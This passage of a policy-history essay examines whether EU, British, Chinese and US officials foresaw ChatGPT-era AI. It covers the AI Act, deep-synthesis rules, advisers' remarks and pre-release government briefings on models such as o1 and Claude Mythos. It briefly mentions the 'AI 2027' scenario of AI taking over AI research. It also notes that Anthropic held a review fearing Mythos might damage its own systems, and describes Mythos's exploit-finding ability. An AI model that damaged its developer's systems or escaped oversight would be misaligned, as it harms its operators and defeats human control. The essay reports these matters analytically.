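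The next changes came from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws under a presidency that rotates every six months. Slovenia held the presidency in late 2021. After 18 governments had commented in writing (Council of the EU, 2021), Slovenia presented a compromise text on 30 November, exactly a year before ChatGPT's release. Slovenia proposed leaving general-purpose AI out of the law unless someone combined it with a high-risk use. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), Slovenian officials reasoned that such systems had no "intended purpose" to regulate. Their examples of what the systems could do included question answering and translation, so they had noticed some of the abilities that would make ChatGPT famous.

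France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exclusion in May. It wanted developers of general-purpose systems to meet some of the high-risk obligations if customers might use the systems for high-risk purposes, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The French text, which the Council of the EU (2022) circulated, also covered open-source systems and required developers to cooperate with the businesses that built on their systems.

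Suppose a company sells a language model and a recruitment agency adapts it to rank job applicants. Under the Slovenian text, the agency would have to meet the high-risk requirements and the company would have no duties. Under the French text, the company would have some duties too, even if it had never thought about recruitment.

French officials could have changed course on public information alone. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, had urged the EU to cover general-purpose systems in its AI law, and researchers at Stanford had published a long report on the risks of what they called "foundation models". By May 2022 GPT-3 was also on sale to the public. Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* later reported that experts complained the risks had always been clear and said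 they had told EU officials so when work on the law began.

The Council's last draft of the AI Act before ChatGPT is dated 25 November 2022, and ministers approved it on 6 December. The draft covered general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements should apply to them. National governments had been debating such systems before ChatGPT came out, as MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* pointed out, although Volpicelli (2023), in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, reported for Politico that the chatbot was sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board".

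In February 2023 the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, called for a redraft to cover AI that generates text without human oversight, according to The European Conservative, a magazine. By March Tudorache was promising rules for "foundational models in particular". In June Parliament voted for a separate set of duties for foundation models, a category absent from the Commission's 2021 proposal. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks, check their training data and register their models. Those whose models generated content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament's negotiators had worked out most of this approach in about four months, roughly two years after the Commission proposed the law.

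Tudorache told the Associated Press in May that ChatGPT "kind of boom, exploded," and that any remaining doubts about whether the law should deal with such systems quickly vanished. The agency reported that AI's rapid rise had caught EU officials off guard, and that lawmakers had been unsure how to include general-purpose systems or whether they needed to. Tudorache and his colleagues had known that the technology existed but disagreed about how much it mattered, and the public's reaction to ChatGPT settled the question.

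Negotiators agreed on the final terms in December 2023. Deutsch (2023) reported in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* that developers of general-purpose systems would have to meet basic transparency requirements unless they provided the systems free and open-source. The original scheme relied on national regulators, so the Council of the EU also planned a central AI Office to supervise the models.

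According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, the final definition covers models that learn from large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning from unlabelled data, as GPT-3 did. Under the Act, regulators also presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training compute exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 30 times that of GPT-3. EU lawmakers had thus accepted compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, almost four years after the scaling-laws paper gave the public reason to do so.

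### Britain's AI strategy and the events of 2023

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes it would bring. A non-aligned system is one whose goals differ from what people want. Few governments had said anything like this in an official strategy.

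However, the sentence is almost impossible to score as a forecast, because the officials gave no date and did not say what kind of system might become AGI or what signs would show that it was close. Their plans suggest that they did not know. The Office for AI, the unit responsible for the subject, was to coordinate work on assessing long-term risks, including an evaluation of how much technical expertise the government had. The officials also wanted the government to monitor AI's progress more precisely and without delay. A government with a secret forecast would have had less need to start with these steps.

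The idea was familiar in Britain. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a bestseller on the dangers of superintelligent machines in 2014, Cambridge had a research centre on existential risk, and DeepMind had been openly trying to build AGI in London for a decade. The rest of the strategy had equally public origins. The University of Birmingham (2021) called it "reassuringly familiar" and traced it to a 2017 report on growing the British AI industry and a roadmap published earlier in 2021 by the AI Council, a group of outside advisers.

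Most of the strategy was about skills, investment and helping businesses use AI. Horton (2021), in *Government unveils ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower"*, reported that the government also planned a white paper, or formal policy proposal, on regulation. The government had meant to publish it in early 2022, but in July it instead released a shorter policy paper, which proposed that existing regulators apply broad principles in their own fields.

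The white paper finally appeared on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT and two weeks after GPT-4. The government kept the plan it had outlined the previous July, before ChatGPT's release. The paper discussed foundation models, but the government thought it was too early to regulate them specifically and proposed no new law.

The spending decisions give a different impression. On 24 April the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. In June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Two months earlier he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* asking companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". On 1 and 2 November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause serious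 or even catastrophic harm. Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent institute, which now tests frontier models before release.

The British government wrote about the risks of AGI in 2021 but did most of its spending on them after ChatGPT came out. Some British officials had clearly been worried about AGI early, and that probably helped the government move quickly in 2023. Yet they had been unable or unwilling to get the government to spend much on the problem while the only evidence was in research papers.

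A week before the summit, Sunak also published the government's analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence community, and called this a highly unusual step. The analysts expected that, up to 2025, generative AI would mainly make existing threats such as fraud and cyber attacks faster and more widespread. Outside researchers had been saying much the same for years. The agencies may have held back their most sensitive findings, but the published part contained no discovery about AI itself.

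### China's rules on generated content

China's regulators came closest to describing ChatGPT before it existed. The *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), issued by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, govern "deep synthesis", the agency's name for technology that generates or alters content. The agency published a draft in January 2022, approved the final version on 3 November and signed it with two ministries on 25 November. It posted the rules online on 11 December, and they took effect on 10 January 2023.

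Another translation, the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), includes the full list of what the rules cover:

- text, including whole passages, changes of style and question-and-answer dialogues;
- speech, including text-to-speech and altered voices;
- music and other sounds;
- faces and gestures in images and video, including face swaps;
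- other images, whether the software generates, enhances or repairs them;
- digital characters and virtual scenes.

Companies had to check their users' identities, review both what users typed and what the software produced, and attach a hidden mark to the output. They also had to visibly label anything that might mislead people, such as writing or conversation that imitated a person.

Although the agency posted the final rules eleven days after ChatGPT's release, the January draft already covered text generation and question-and-answer dialogues, according to the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). For ordinary images, the draft covered only editing, such as repairing a picture, and the final version added generating them. Between the two versions, OpenAI had opened its image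 generator DALL-E 2 to the public and another company had released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. The drafters probably just noticed these products, as millions of other people did.

The rules grew out of a scandal over face swaps. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a February 2019 video in which an internet user put one actress's face on another's body, and a face-swapping app called Zao that became hugely popular that August. Chinese officials were then using the term "deepfakes". In May 2020 the research arm of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, argued that this term stigmatised a useful technology, proposed "deep synthesis" instead, and described many commercial uses for it. Regulators adopted both the name and the wider definition, which included text, although Sheehan thinks they may have been planning broad rules anyway.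 Tencent's lobbying may therefore have backfired and helped lead China to regulate chatbots before ChatGPT.

In a note accompanying the Chinese text of the draft, the drafters said they had visited companies, research institutes and universities, studied problems and regulations in China and abroad, and held seminars with technical and legal experts. According to Sheehan, the agency relies on such advice because its own expertise is limited. When its officials met staff from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, they understood so little about the algorithms that the staff had to explain them with metaphors. Large language models were also publicly known in China. A Chinese model called WuDao 2.0 made headlines in 2021, according to Cravath's *ChatGPT and Text Fakes*.

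The Chinese drafters defined training data as "annotated or benchmark datasets", which suits a face-recognition system but not a language model that learns mostly from unlabelled text. The definition shows they were far from expecting the models that came next. JASON and the US national security commission had relied on the same older picture of machine learning, but the Chinese drafters signed their document two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper.

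The agency soon decided that the new rules were not enough. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) gives several reasons. The drafters had worried mainly about deepfakes, and the labels they required for fake videos were less useful for a chatbot's answers. The rules did not address how the technology was becoming more general-purpose, and they applied only to online services. The agency published a new draft in April 2023, and in July it and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Chinese central government, 2023).

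Many of the requirements they added covered how developers make the models. Developers had to use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and try to make their training data more accurate and diverse. Those who hired people to label data had to give them clear instructions and check their work. The measures also made companies responsible for what their services produced and required them to retrain a model that generated illegal content. For labelling generated images and video, the officials referred companies to the deep synthesis rules.

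The overlap between the two sets of rules suggests that the 2022 drafters had identified the right technology, but Sheehan concludes that they did not anticipate how powerful or popular the new language models would be. OpenAI's staff had not foreseen the popularity either.

### Surprise and politics

Some of these changes would have happened even if no one had been surprised. Parliament routinely amends the Commission's proposals, and governments change position when their interests do. France had brought general-purpose AI into the draft law in May 2022, but in November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models. French officials knew at least as much about AI as they had 18 months earlier, but France now had a promising developer of its own, Mistral, which said that strict rules would hold back European companies.

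The EU has since reopened the Act. In April 2026 national governments were negotiating over which authorities should supervise certain AI systems and how long companies should have to make generated content detectable, according to the Council of the EU (2026). These disputes are about power and the cost of compliance, so even frequent amendments would not by themselves show that AI had surprised EU officials.

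Politics mattered in Britain too. Britain changed prime minister twice between the strategy and the white paper, and Sunak wanted the country to lead the world on AI safety. He might have held a summit even if his officials had expected ChatGPT, but he would have had trouble persuading other leaders to come.

China's case is harder to interpret because, as Sheehan explains, its regulators often issue a regulation quickly, see what works and then replace it. Their April 2023 draft rules on generative AI required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. In July they asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted services that companies did not offer to the public. Language models had not changed much in those three months, but Chinese companies and scholars had been arguing for looser rules, and the government wanted a strong AI industry.

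The agency's speed is better evidence that ChatGPT surprised it than the revision itself. The deep synthesis rules took ten months to go from draft to final text, after years of preparation. The generative AI measures took three months, and their first draft appeared less than five months after ChatGPT. No deadline forced the agency to sign the earlier rules on 25 November, so if it had known what OpenAI was about to release, it could have waited a few weeks or at least dealt with training on unlabelled text.

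## What White House advisers later said, and what the classified record can show

The belief that the US government knew first comes in good part from remarks that President Biden's advisers made as they left office or afterwards. Ben Buchanan and Jake Sullivan both had security clearances and have spoken about AI at length. As national security adviser, Sullivan had access to more secrets than almost anyone else in the government. Most of the classified record will stay closed for decades, and until it opens, their accounts are among the best substitutes.

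### What Buchanan said

Buchanan told Ezra Klein in the New York Times interview of March 2025 that he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear". Later, in a passage that Marcus quotes, he said one could consistently "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology would arrive soon without having a full plan for 2027 or 2028. Outsiders extrapolate from trends like these too. The main trends were in training compute, prediction error and test scores, and most of the data were public, at least until OpenAI stopped publishing some of its figures in 2023.

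Companies may have supplied a few of the points on Buchanan's lines. In March 2024, while he was still in office, he told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that one of the things he valued most from the private sector was a detailed technical understanding of how fast AI was moving and what it could do. But one more data point adds little to a steady trend. If scores on a test rise by about ten points a year, an outsider will expect ten more next year. An official who hears the next model's score in confidence learns whether the rise was eight or twelve, which is useful but not surprising. Private access is much more useful when a model does something that couldn't be predicted from the trend.

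According to Marcus, Klein gave few reasons for thinking that AGI was close, except that people in industry and government had told him so. If the people in government had learned much of what they knew from industry, Klein was partly counting the same evidence twice.

Buchanan has also said many times that AI is the first revolutionary technology in generations to come from the private sector. He told The Cipher Brief that this had not happened for at least a hundred years, and told ChinaTalk that AI was probably the first such technology since the railroad. In Practical AI's *AI policy and the battle for computing power* (2026), he said Washington paid for most AI research from the 1960s to the 1980s but had largely stopped by the 1990s. As a result, he said, it lacked the built-in knowledge of AI that it had of nuclear weapons or satellites, which it had funded from the start.

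Buchanan's history slightly overstates the government's role. Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone company, invented the transistor in 1947. He counted microprocessors among the technologies that the government had shaped, but Intel designed the first commercial one for a Japanese calculator maker. His account of AI itself is better supported, because private companies trained GPT-3, GPT-4 and their main rivals. This was public information, and it counts against the idea that the government had a better model in secret.

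In late 2025, ChinaTalk's host asked Buchanan about the government's ability to understand emerging technologies. "It's nascent," he replied, "and it got better during the four years I was there." He was describing the government in general, but then turned to the intelligence agencies. He thought they needed a change as large as the one in the early Cold War, when the United States built entire agencies to spy from space and to work out what the Soviet Union was doing there.

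Buchanan named some intelligence leaders who did understand AI: David Cohen, the deputy director of the CIA; Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence; and Charles Luftig, who worked in her office. He also praised Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief AI officer, who had since lost his job. But he did not say when they had come to understand AI, or that any of them had expected ChatGPT. He had never worked in an intelligence agency, and one could have kept a programme secret from him.

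### What Sullivan said

Sullivan's best-known remark is a paraphrase by Axios. Three days before he left office in January 2025, he called two journalists to warn them about AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported him as saying that, unlike atomic weapons, space and the internet, AI was developing outside government and security clearances, in the hands of private companies. Axios also quotes him directly on "the sheer capability in the hands of a private actor", which means much the same.

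He said on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, that AI was the first technology he could think of that had such profound uses in national security and that the government "really had very little to do with". The interview took place in August 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*.

He said more on the podcast about what he learned in office. He met the heads of all the frontier AI laboratories, along with investors, academics and technologists who were sceptical of AI. Seeing language models demonstrated early in his time as national security adviser affected him in a way that descriptions had not. He took office in January 2021, so some of these demonstrations may have come before ChatGPT. He did not say whether companies showed him unreleased models then, which would have briefly given him knowledge that outsiders lacked, or GPT-3, which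 paying customers could already use.

None of this gave him a date for AGI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that very powerful AI might arrive within a couple of years and that governments should plan for it, but that it was not certain even by 2030, because very intelligent people disagreed. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 forecast had turned out well, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people. Sullivan shared it widely and called people to ask how right it was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others thought it less so.

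He had been out of office for about three months when the scenario appeared, so he may have missed some recent intelligence. But after four years with access to the government's secrets, he was calling technologists about a document that anyone could read online. That would be surprising if the government had a secret forecast that had settled the matter.

### Hindsight and self-interest

People misremember their own forecasts even when they have no reason to lie. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their estimates. For outcomes they believed had happened, the students tended to remember their estimates as higher than they had been.

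Sullivan's memory of the early demonstrations is open to this error, since he gave no dates and published nothing about them at the time. Buchanan's memory is less open to it for the period after 2020, when he published his article on compute. He also told ChinaTalk that he would love to say he had known where AI was heading when he took it up in 2014 and 2015, but that he simply found it intriguing. His "very clear" is harder to check, because nobody knows what probability he would have put on his trend lines continuing if someone had asked him in 2022.

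Interviewers also introduce bias by seeking out the officials who turned out to be right. The colleague who told "Professor Buchanan" that theory was one thing and practice another remains anonymous. If AI had stalled in 2021, Buchanan would have been an academic who had talked the government into an expensive mistake, and interviewers might have sought out the colleague instead.

Both men also have something to gain from describing AI as momentous and their own decisions as farsighted. Buchanan was about to publish another book on AI when he spoke to Practical AI, and he told ChinaTalk that he advises Anthropic and other companies. Sullivan told Axios that he wanted to work on the problem in the private sector, though he later became a professor at Harvard. They may also flatter the companies by stressing how far ahead of the government those companies were.

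That last bias is less of a worry because the claim predates their departure. Buchanan told The Cipher Brief while still in office that the government was not inventing this technology, and his White House colleague Anne Neuberger had said much the same in 2023.

### What companies showed officials

By 2024 officials did know some things about frontier AI that outsiders could not. They learned most of them from the companies.

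President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created a formal reporting channel. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make demands of industry, to require developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was ten times the one the EU later adopted. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the American threshold, so the order was aimed at models that did not yet exist.

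Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for models in

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 1,000,000 seconds,

or about 12 days. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of the theoretical speed, which makes it about a month. An official who heard of such a cluster while a company was still building it could have estimated the size of the next model months before its release. This is the kind of information that outsiders lost when OpenAI stopped publishing its training figures.

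The channel ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finished it. Grok 3, which xAI released a few weeks after the revocation, was probably above the threshold by outside estimates, so the government may have had notice of it. But Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had been boasting publicly about its cluster of 100,000 chips since the previous summer.

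Officials also began to test models before release. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024. It shared the results with its American counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two institutes then tested an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings within about a month of each model's release. The American testers found that o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tried. The challenges were publicly available, so a competent outsider could have run much the same test once OpenAI released o1.

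The o1 model is the best candidate for real foreknowledge in this period because it was a new kind of product. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it did far better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. In August 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had demonstrated the technology to American national security officials that summer. The company released a preview on 12 September, so the officials were ahead of the public by between a few weeks and about three months. Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project, so an informed outsider would have known roughly what was coming but not how well it worked. The company's demonstration therefore gave officials a modest but real advantage.

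With few exceptions, the companies decided how much to share. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and took details about its technology. According to The New York Times, which revealed the breach more than a year later, the company did not tell the FBI, because executives believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

Intelligence on foreign developers was the only important source of information that was classified from the start. American agencies may have intercepted messages from Chinese laboratories, counted their smuggled chips or learned about models they had not released. Outsiders can't know how much of this intelligence the agencies had. But they could not have learned much about the frontier this way, because the leading developers were American and the law sharply restricts how US intelligence agencies may collect information on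 American companies. Their intelligence powers were mostly useful for watching developers behind the leaders, some of which, such as DeepSeek, published detailed papers anyway.

### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Buchanan had told The Cipher Brief that it was due at the end of July and invited readers to hold him to the deadline. *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) reported that its stated purpose was to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI" for national security. According to CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, it focused on frontier models, which need vastly more computing power than earlier kinds of AI.

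The day before, senior officials briefed reporters anonymously. According to the White House transcript, they said that the private sector had driven the current wave of frontier AI. They were directing agencies to gain access to the most powerful systems and use them, which would often require a lot of procurement work. They also wanted pilots and experiments to find out which missions the systems suited. These are instructions for agencies new to the technology, since agencies that had secretly run something like GPT-4 for years would already have known much of this.

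The deadlines support the same conclusion. Biden gave the NSA 120 days to develop the ability to test quickly, in classified settings, how much AI models could help with cyber attacks. He told the Department of Energy, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, to develop similar tests for nuclear risks. Some staff at both agencies had surely tried the models already, but Biden evidently thought the agencies lacked the capability he was ordering.

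Sullivan later told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the United States led at the frontier but was "behind the curve" in using AI for national security. The host had heard that the White House still had no ChatGPT or anything similar, and that staff ran queries at home and tried to memorise the results. Sullivan acknowledged the problem and said that he had used such tools much less in office than after leaving, although he had worked on AI policy every day. He blamed the government's slow culture and the legal difficulties of using AI on classified systems.

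Two things weaken this evidence. An agency can expect a technology and still fail to adopt it. The White House also wanted to frighten the agencies into moving faster, so it had a reason to exaggerate how far behind they were. In a speech on the day of the signing, Sullivan warned that "we risk squandering our hard-earned lead", FedScoop reported. But the agencies helped write the document, so they could have objected to a description that was badly wrong. Sullivan (2024) opened *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* by thanking colleagues from the intelligence community and the Pentagon for their work on the document.

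The agencies had used AI for decades, but their experience with expert systems or image recognition did not prepare them for large language models. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many people in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would say that of course they did AI, and had funded a lot of the research in the 1980s. He thought this missed the point, because there had been a "paradigm shift within AI".

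The memorandum's classified annex could contain the missing forecast, although officials on the call said that it "primarily addresses adversary threats". The annex dates from October 2024, so it would show what the agencies had expected before ChatGPT only if someone had chosen to record it.

### What silence is worth

No public document shows that an intelligence agency secretly foresaw modern AI. The more likely such a document would be to become public, the more its absence suggests that no agency did. The following example illustrates this with numbers, **all of which are invented**.

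Suppose that, before looking at the public record, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an agency had secret foresight. They put the chance that no trace would have become public by now at 30% if the agency had foresight and 95% if it did not. The remaining 5% is the chance that an agency without foresight produced something that looks like it, such as a boastful press release or a lucky memo.

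Now imagine 1,000 worlds that fit these assumptions. In 200 of them the agency had foresight, and 60 of those show no trace. In the other 800 it did not, and 760 of those show no trace. We know that we are in one of the 820 worlds without a trace, and so the chance that the agency had foresight is

60 ÷ 820 ≈ 7%.

The silence has cut the probability by almost two-thirds. But perhaps the agency is very good at keeping secrets, and the chance of no trace should be 80% instead of 30%. Then 160 of the 200 worlds with foresight show no trace, and the answer becomes

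160 ÷ 920 ≈ 17%,

which is hardly below the original 20%. The starting point matters as well:

| Chance of secret foresight before looking | After silence, if 30% of such secrets leave no trace | After silence, if 80% leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 7% | 17% |
| 50% | 24% | 46% |

The probability falls in every row. Silence can support belief in a secret only if a public trace is *less* likely when there is a secret than when there isn't. Believers sometimes treat the lack of evidence as a sign of how well the government has hidden the secret, but at best they can argue that it is very weak evidence either way.

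They would be right about a small discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out a method of encryption that three MIT researchers published independently in 1977. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. He needed no equipment and hardly any colleagues, so outsiders had almost nothing to notice. An agency could have discovered scaling laws in a similar way, since a small team can measure them with fairly cheap models. An analyst could also have read the GPT-3 paper and written a secret memo with the right forecast. The 80% figure may even be too low for secrets like these.

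A secret frontier model would be harder to hide, though not in every respect. These are the traces one might expect:

- Budgets are a weaker clue than they seem. Congress gave the intelligence agencies about $100 billion in fiscal 2023, and the government publishes little beyond the totals. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, or about 0.1% of that.
- Buildings and electricity are not much better. By outside estimates OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, which would draw something like 20 megawatts. Journalists have reported that the NSA's data centre in Utah can draw 65.
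- Hiring is more revealing, because few people knew how to train very large models before 2022, and most of them published their work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Nobody has pointed to a similar gap among language-model researchers. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the government hired probably more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT.
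- Declassified estimates would be the best evidence of all, if one gave a capability and a date. None from before November 2022 has come to light.
- Testimony from former officials, contractors or whistleblowers usually follows a large secret programme sooner or later. So far the testimony mostly describes agencies trying to catch up.

The best evidence against an early secret forecast may be the White House debate over chip controls in 2021 and 2022. Buchanan and his allies badly wanted proof that compute would drive AI, because they had to persuade sceptical colleagues. Everyone who mattered in the debate could have received a classified briefing, but Buchanan says he had no secret proof to offer. An intelligence agency might have had some and kept it from them, but then the government as a whole was no better informed.

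Historians may eventually be able to check, because the US government automatically declassifies most records after 25 years. A secret memo about GPT-3 from the summer of 2020 would reach that point at the end of 2045. But agencies can obtain exemptions, and often do for anything that might reveal their sources and methods.

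## Early access and late warnings in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, officials heard about some new AI models weeks before the public did, but learned of some accidents only weeks or months after they happened. Companies, testers and ministers published many of the dates involved within months, so much of what governments knew about AI in those years is already public.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump described R1 as a wake-up call for American industry.

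Ben Buchanan has since said that the White House began watching DeepSeek in November 2023. DeepSeek published its first model, a program for writing code, that same month, so the White House noticed the company almost at once. Buchanan also said that V3, the model underneath R1, deserved more notice than it got. DeepSeek posted its models and papers online, so anyone could watch the company just as closely.

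Several outsiders drew attention to DeepSeek in 2024. In May, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, pointed out how cheaply DeepSeek could run its V2 model. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese news site that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. ChinaTalk published a translation of the interview in November, the same month DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model.

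DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, with a paper that gave enough detail for readers to estimate its training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each active weight and each token, or small piece of text. V3 used 37 billion of its weights for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

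That is about a sixth of what outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4, and V3 was the better model. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, remarked on the tiny budget the day V3 came out. In late January, within days of the market panic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice a month earlier. Buchanan's view of V3 is the same as the one Amodei had already published.

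So the White House was ahead of investors and most newspapers on DeepSeek, but level with the specialists.

### Trump's advisers on imminent AGI

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it a smaller improvement than they had hoped. Within days David Sacks, who led AI policy at the Trump White House, posted that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were getting similar scores, whereas the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind. His colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and had effectively been proven wrong.

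Sacks was right that the leading models were close in capability, and they have stayed fairly close. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos, an Anthropic model that alarmed several governments, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks. Similar scores show that no company is far ahead, but they don't measure how fast all the companies are advancing.

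Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the permanent body that grew out of Rishi Sunak's taskforce, tests AI models on hacking challenges of increasing difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, the best model succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AI also began to do more of the work of building AI, the first step in the take-off that Sacks thought had been discredited. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February, according to Inc. Russia's (2026) summary of a letter from AISI. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic had not recorded any case of a model developing its successor alone. Sacks and Krishnan may still be right about AGI, since researchers disagree about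 how far off it is, but they were wrong to treat one disappointing product as proof.

Sacks was still sceptical in the spring of 2026, when he posted that a growing number of people were wondering whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf", according to Futurism's *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*. Other officials were more worried and cited security in opposing Anthropic's plan to give its new model to about 70 more organisations. In June Trump signed the executive order on voluntary reviews before release. Officials could take these steps without believing in AGI, because a model that is very good at hacking is dangerous whatever else it can do.

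Ezra Klein, the columnist whose interview with Buchanan ran under the 2025 headline, said in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026) that most members of the new administration seemed to see AI as a normal expansion of capabilities. The Trump White House had inherited the Biden administration's classified files, and its advisers could call the same chief executives. If the files had contained a convincing forecast of AGI, Sacks and Krishnan would probably not have announced the opposite seven months after taking over. They could have ignored such a forecast for political reasons, but they based their argument on a public product launch.

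### Who saw Mythos before April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed officials, on 7 April 2026. It said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, because attackers could use it as easily as defenders.

Anthropic first used the model internally on 24 February, according to its report on the model's risks. Before that, it held a 24-hour review because it was worried the model might damage the company's systems. The next six weeks went roughly as follows.

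| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| March | METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assesses an early version |
| Late March | An error on Anthropic's website exposes documents describing the model |
| Week before the launch | Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hold a call with the heads of AI and security companies |
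| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected organisations access |
| 14 April | The White House budget office tells departments that it is preparing a way for them to use it |

The table lacks an important date, that of the first government briefing. An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026) that the company had briefed senior US officials on the model's full capabilities "prior to any external release". The people it spoke to included staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. If the briefings began on the first day of internal use, officials knew about the model 42 days before the announcement and about a month before the leak. They may have heard something earlier, during the model's training, but a lead of a few weeks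 is more likely.

It is also unclear when government testers first had access to the model itself. Anthropic says that its outside testers included government organisations, but doesn't name them or say when they started. AISI published its results in April without saying when it had received the model. The British government doesn't usually disclose such details. When an MP asked in January whether AISI was getting early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such things, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

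Whatever the date, the briefings gave officials information they could not have worked out from published research. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov/FCW that observers had been waiting for some time for a model that could find and exploit flaws at scale. So experts outside government expected the capability, but they did not know when it would come or how big the jump would be. Anyone judging by Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would have badly underestimated Mythos. According to the newsletter *The Zero-Day Monster*, Opus 4.6 almost never built a working attack by itself on tasks where Mythos did so consistently.

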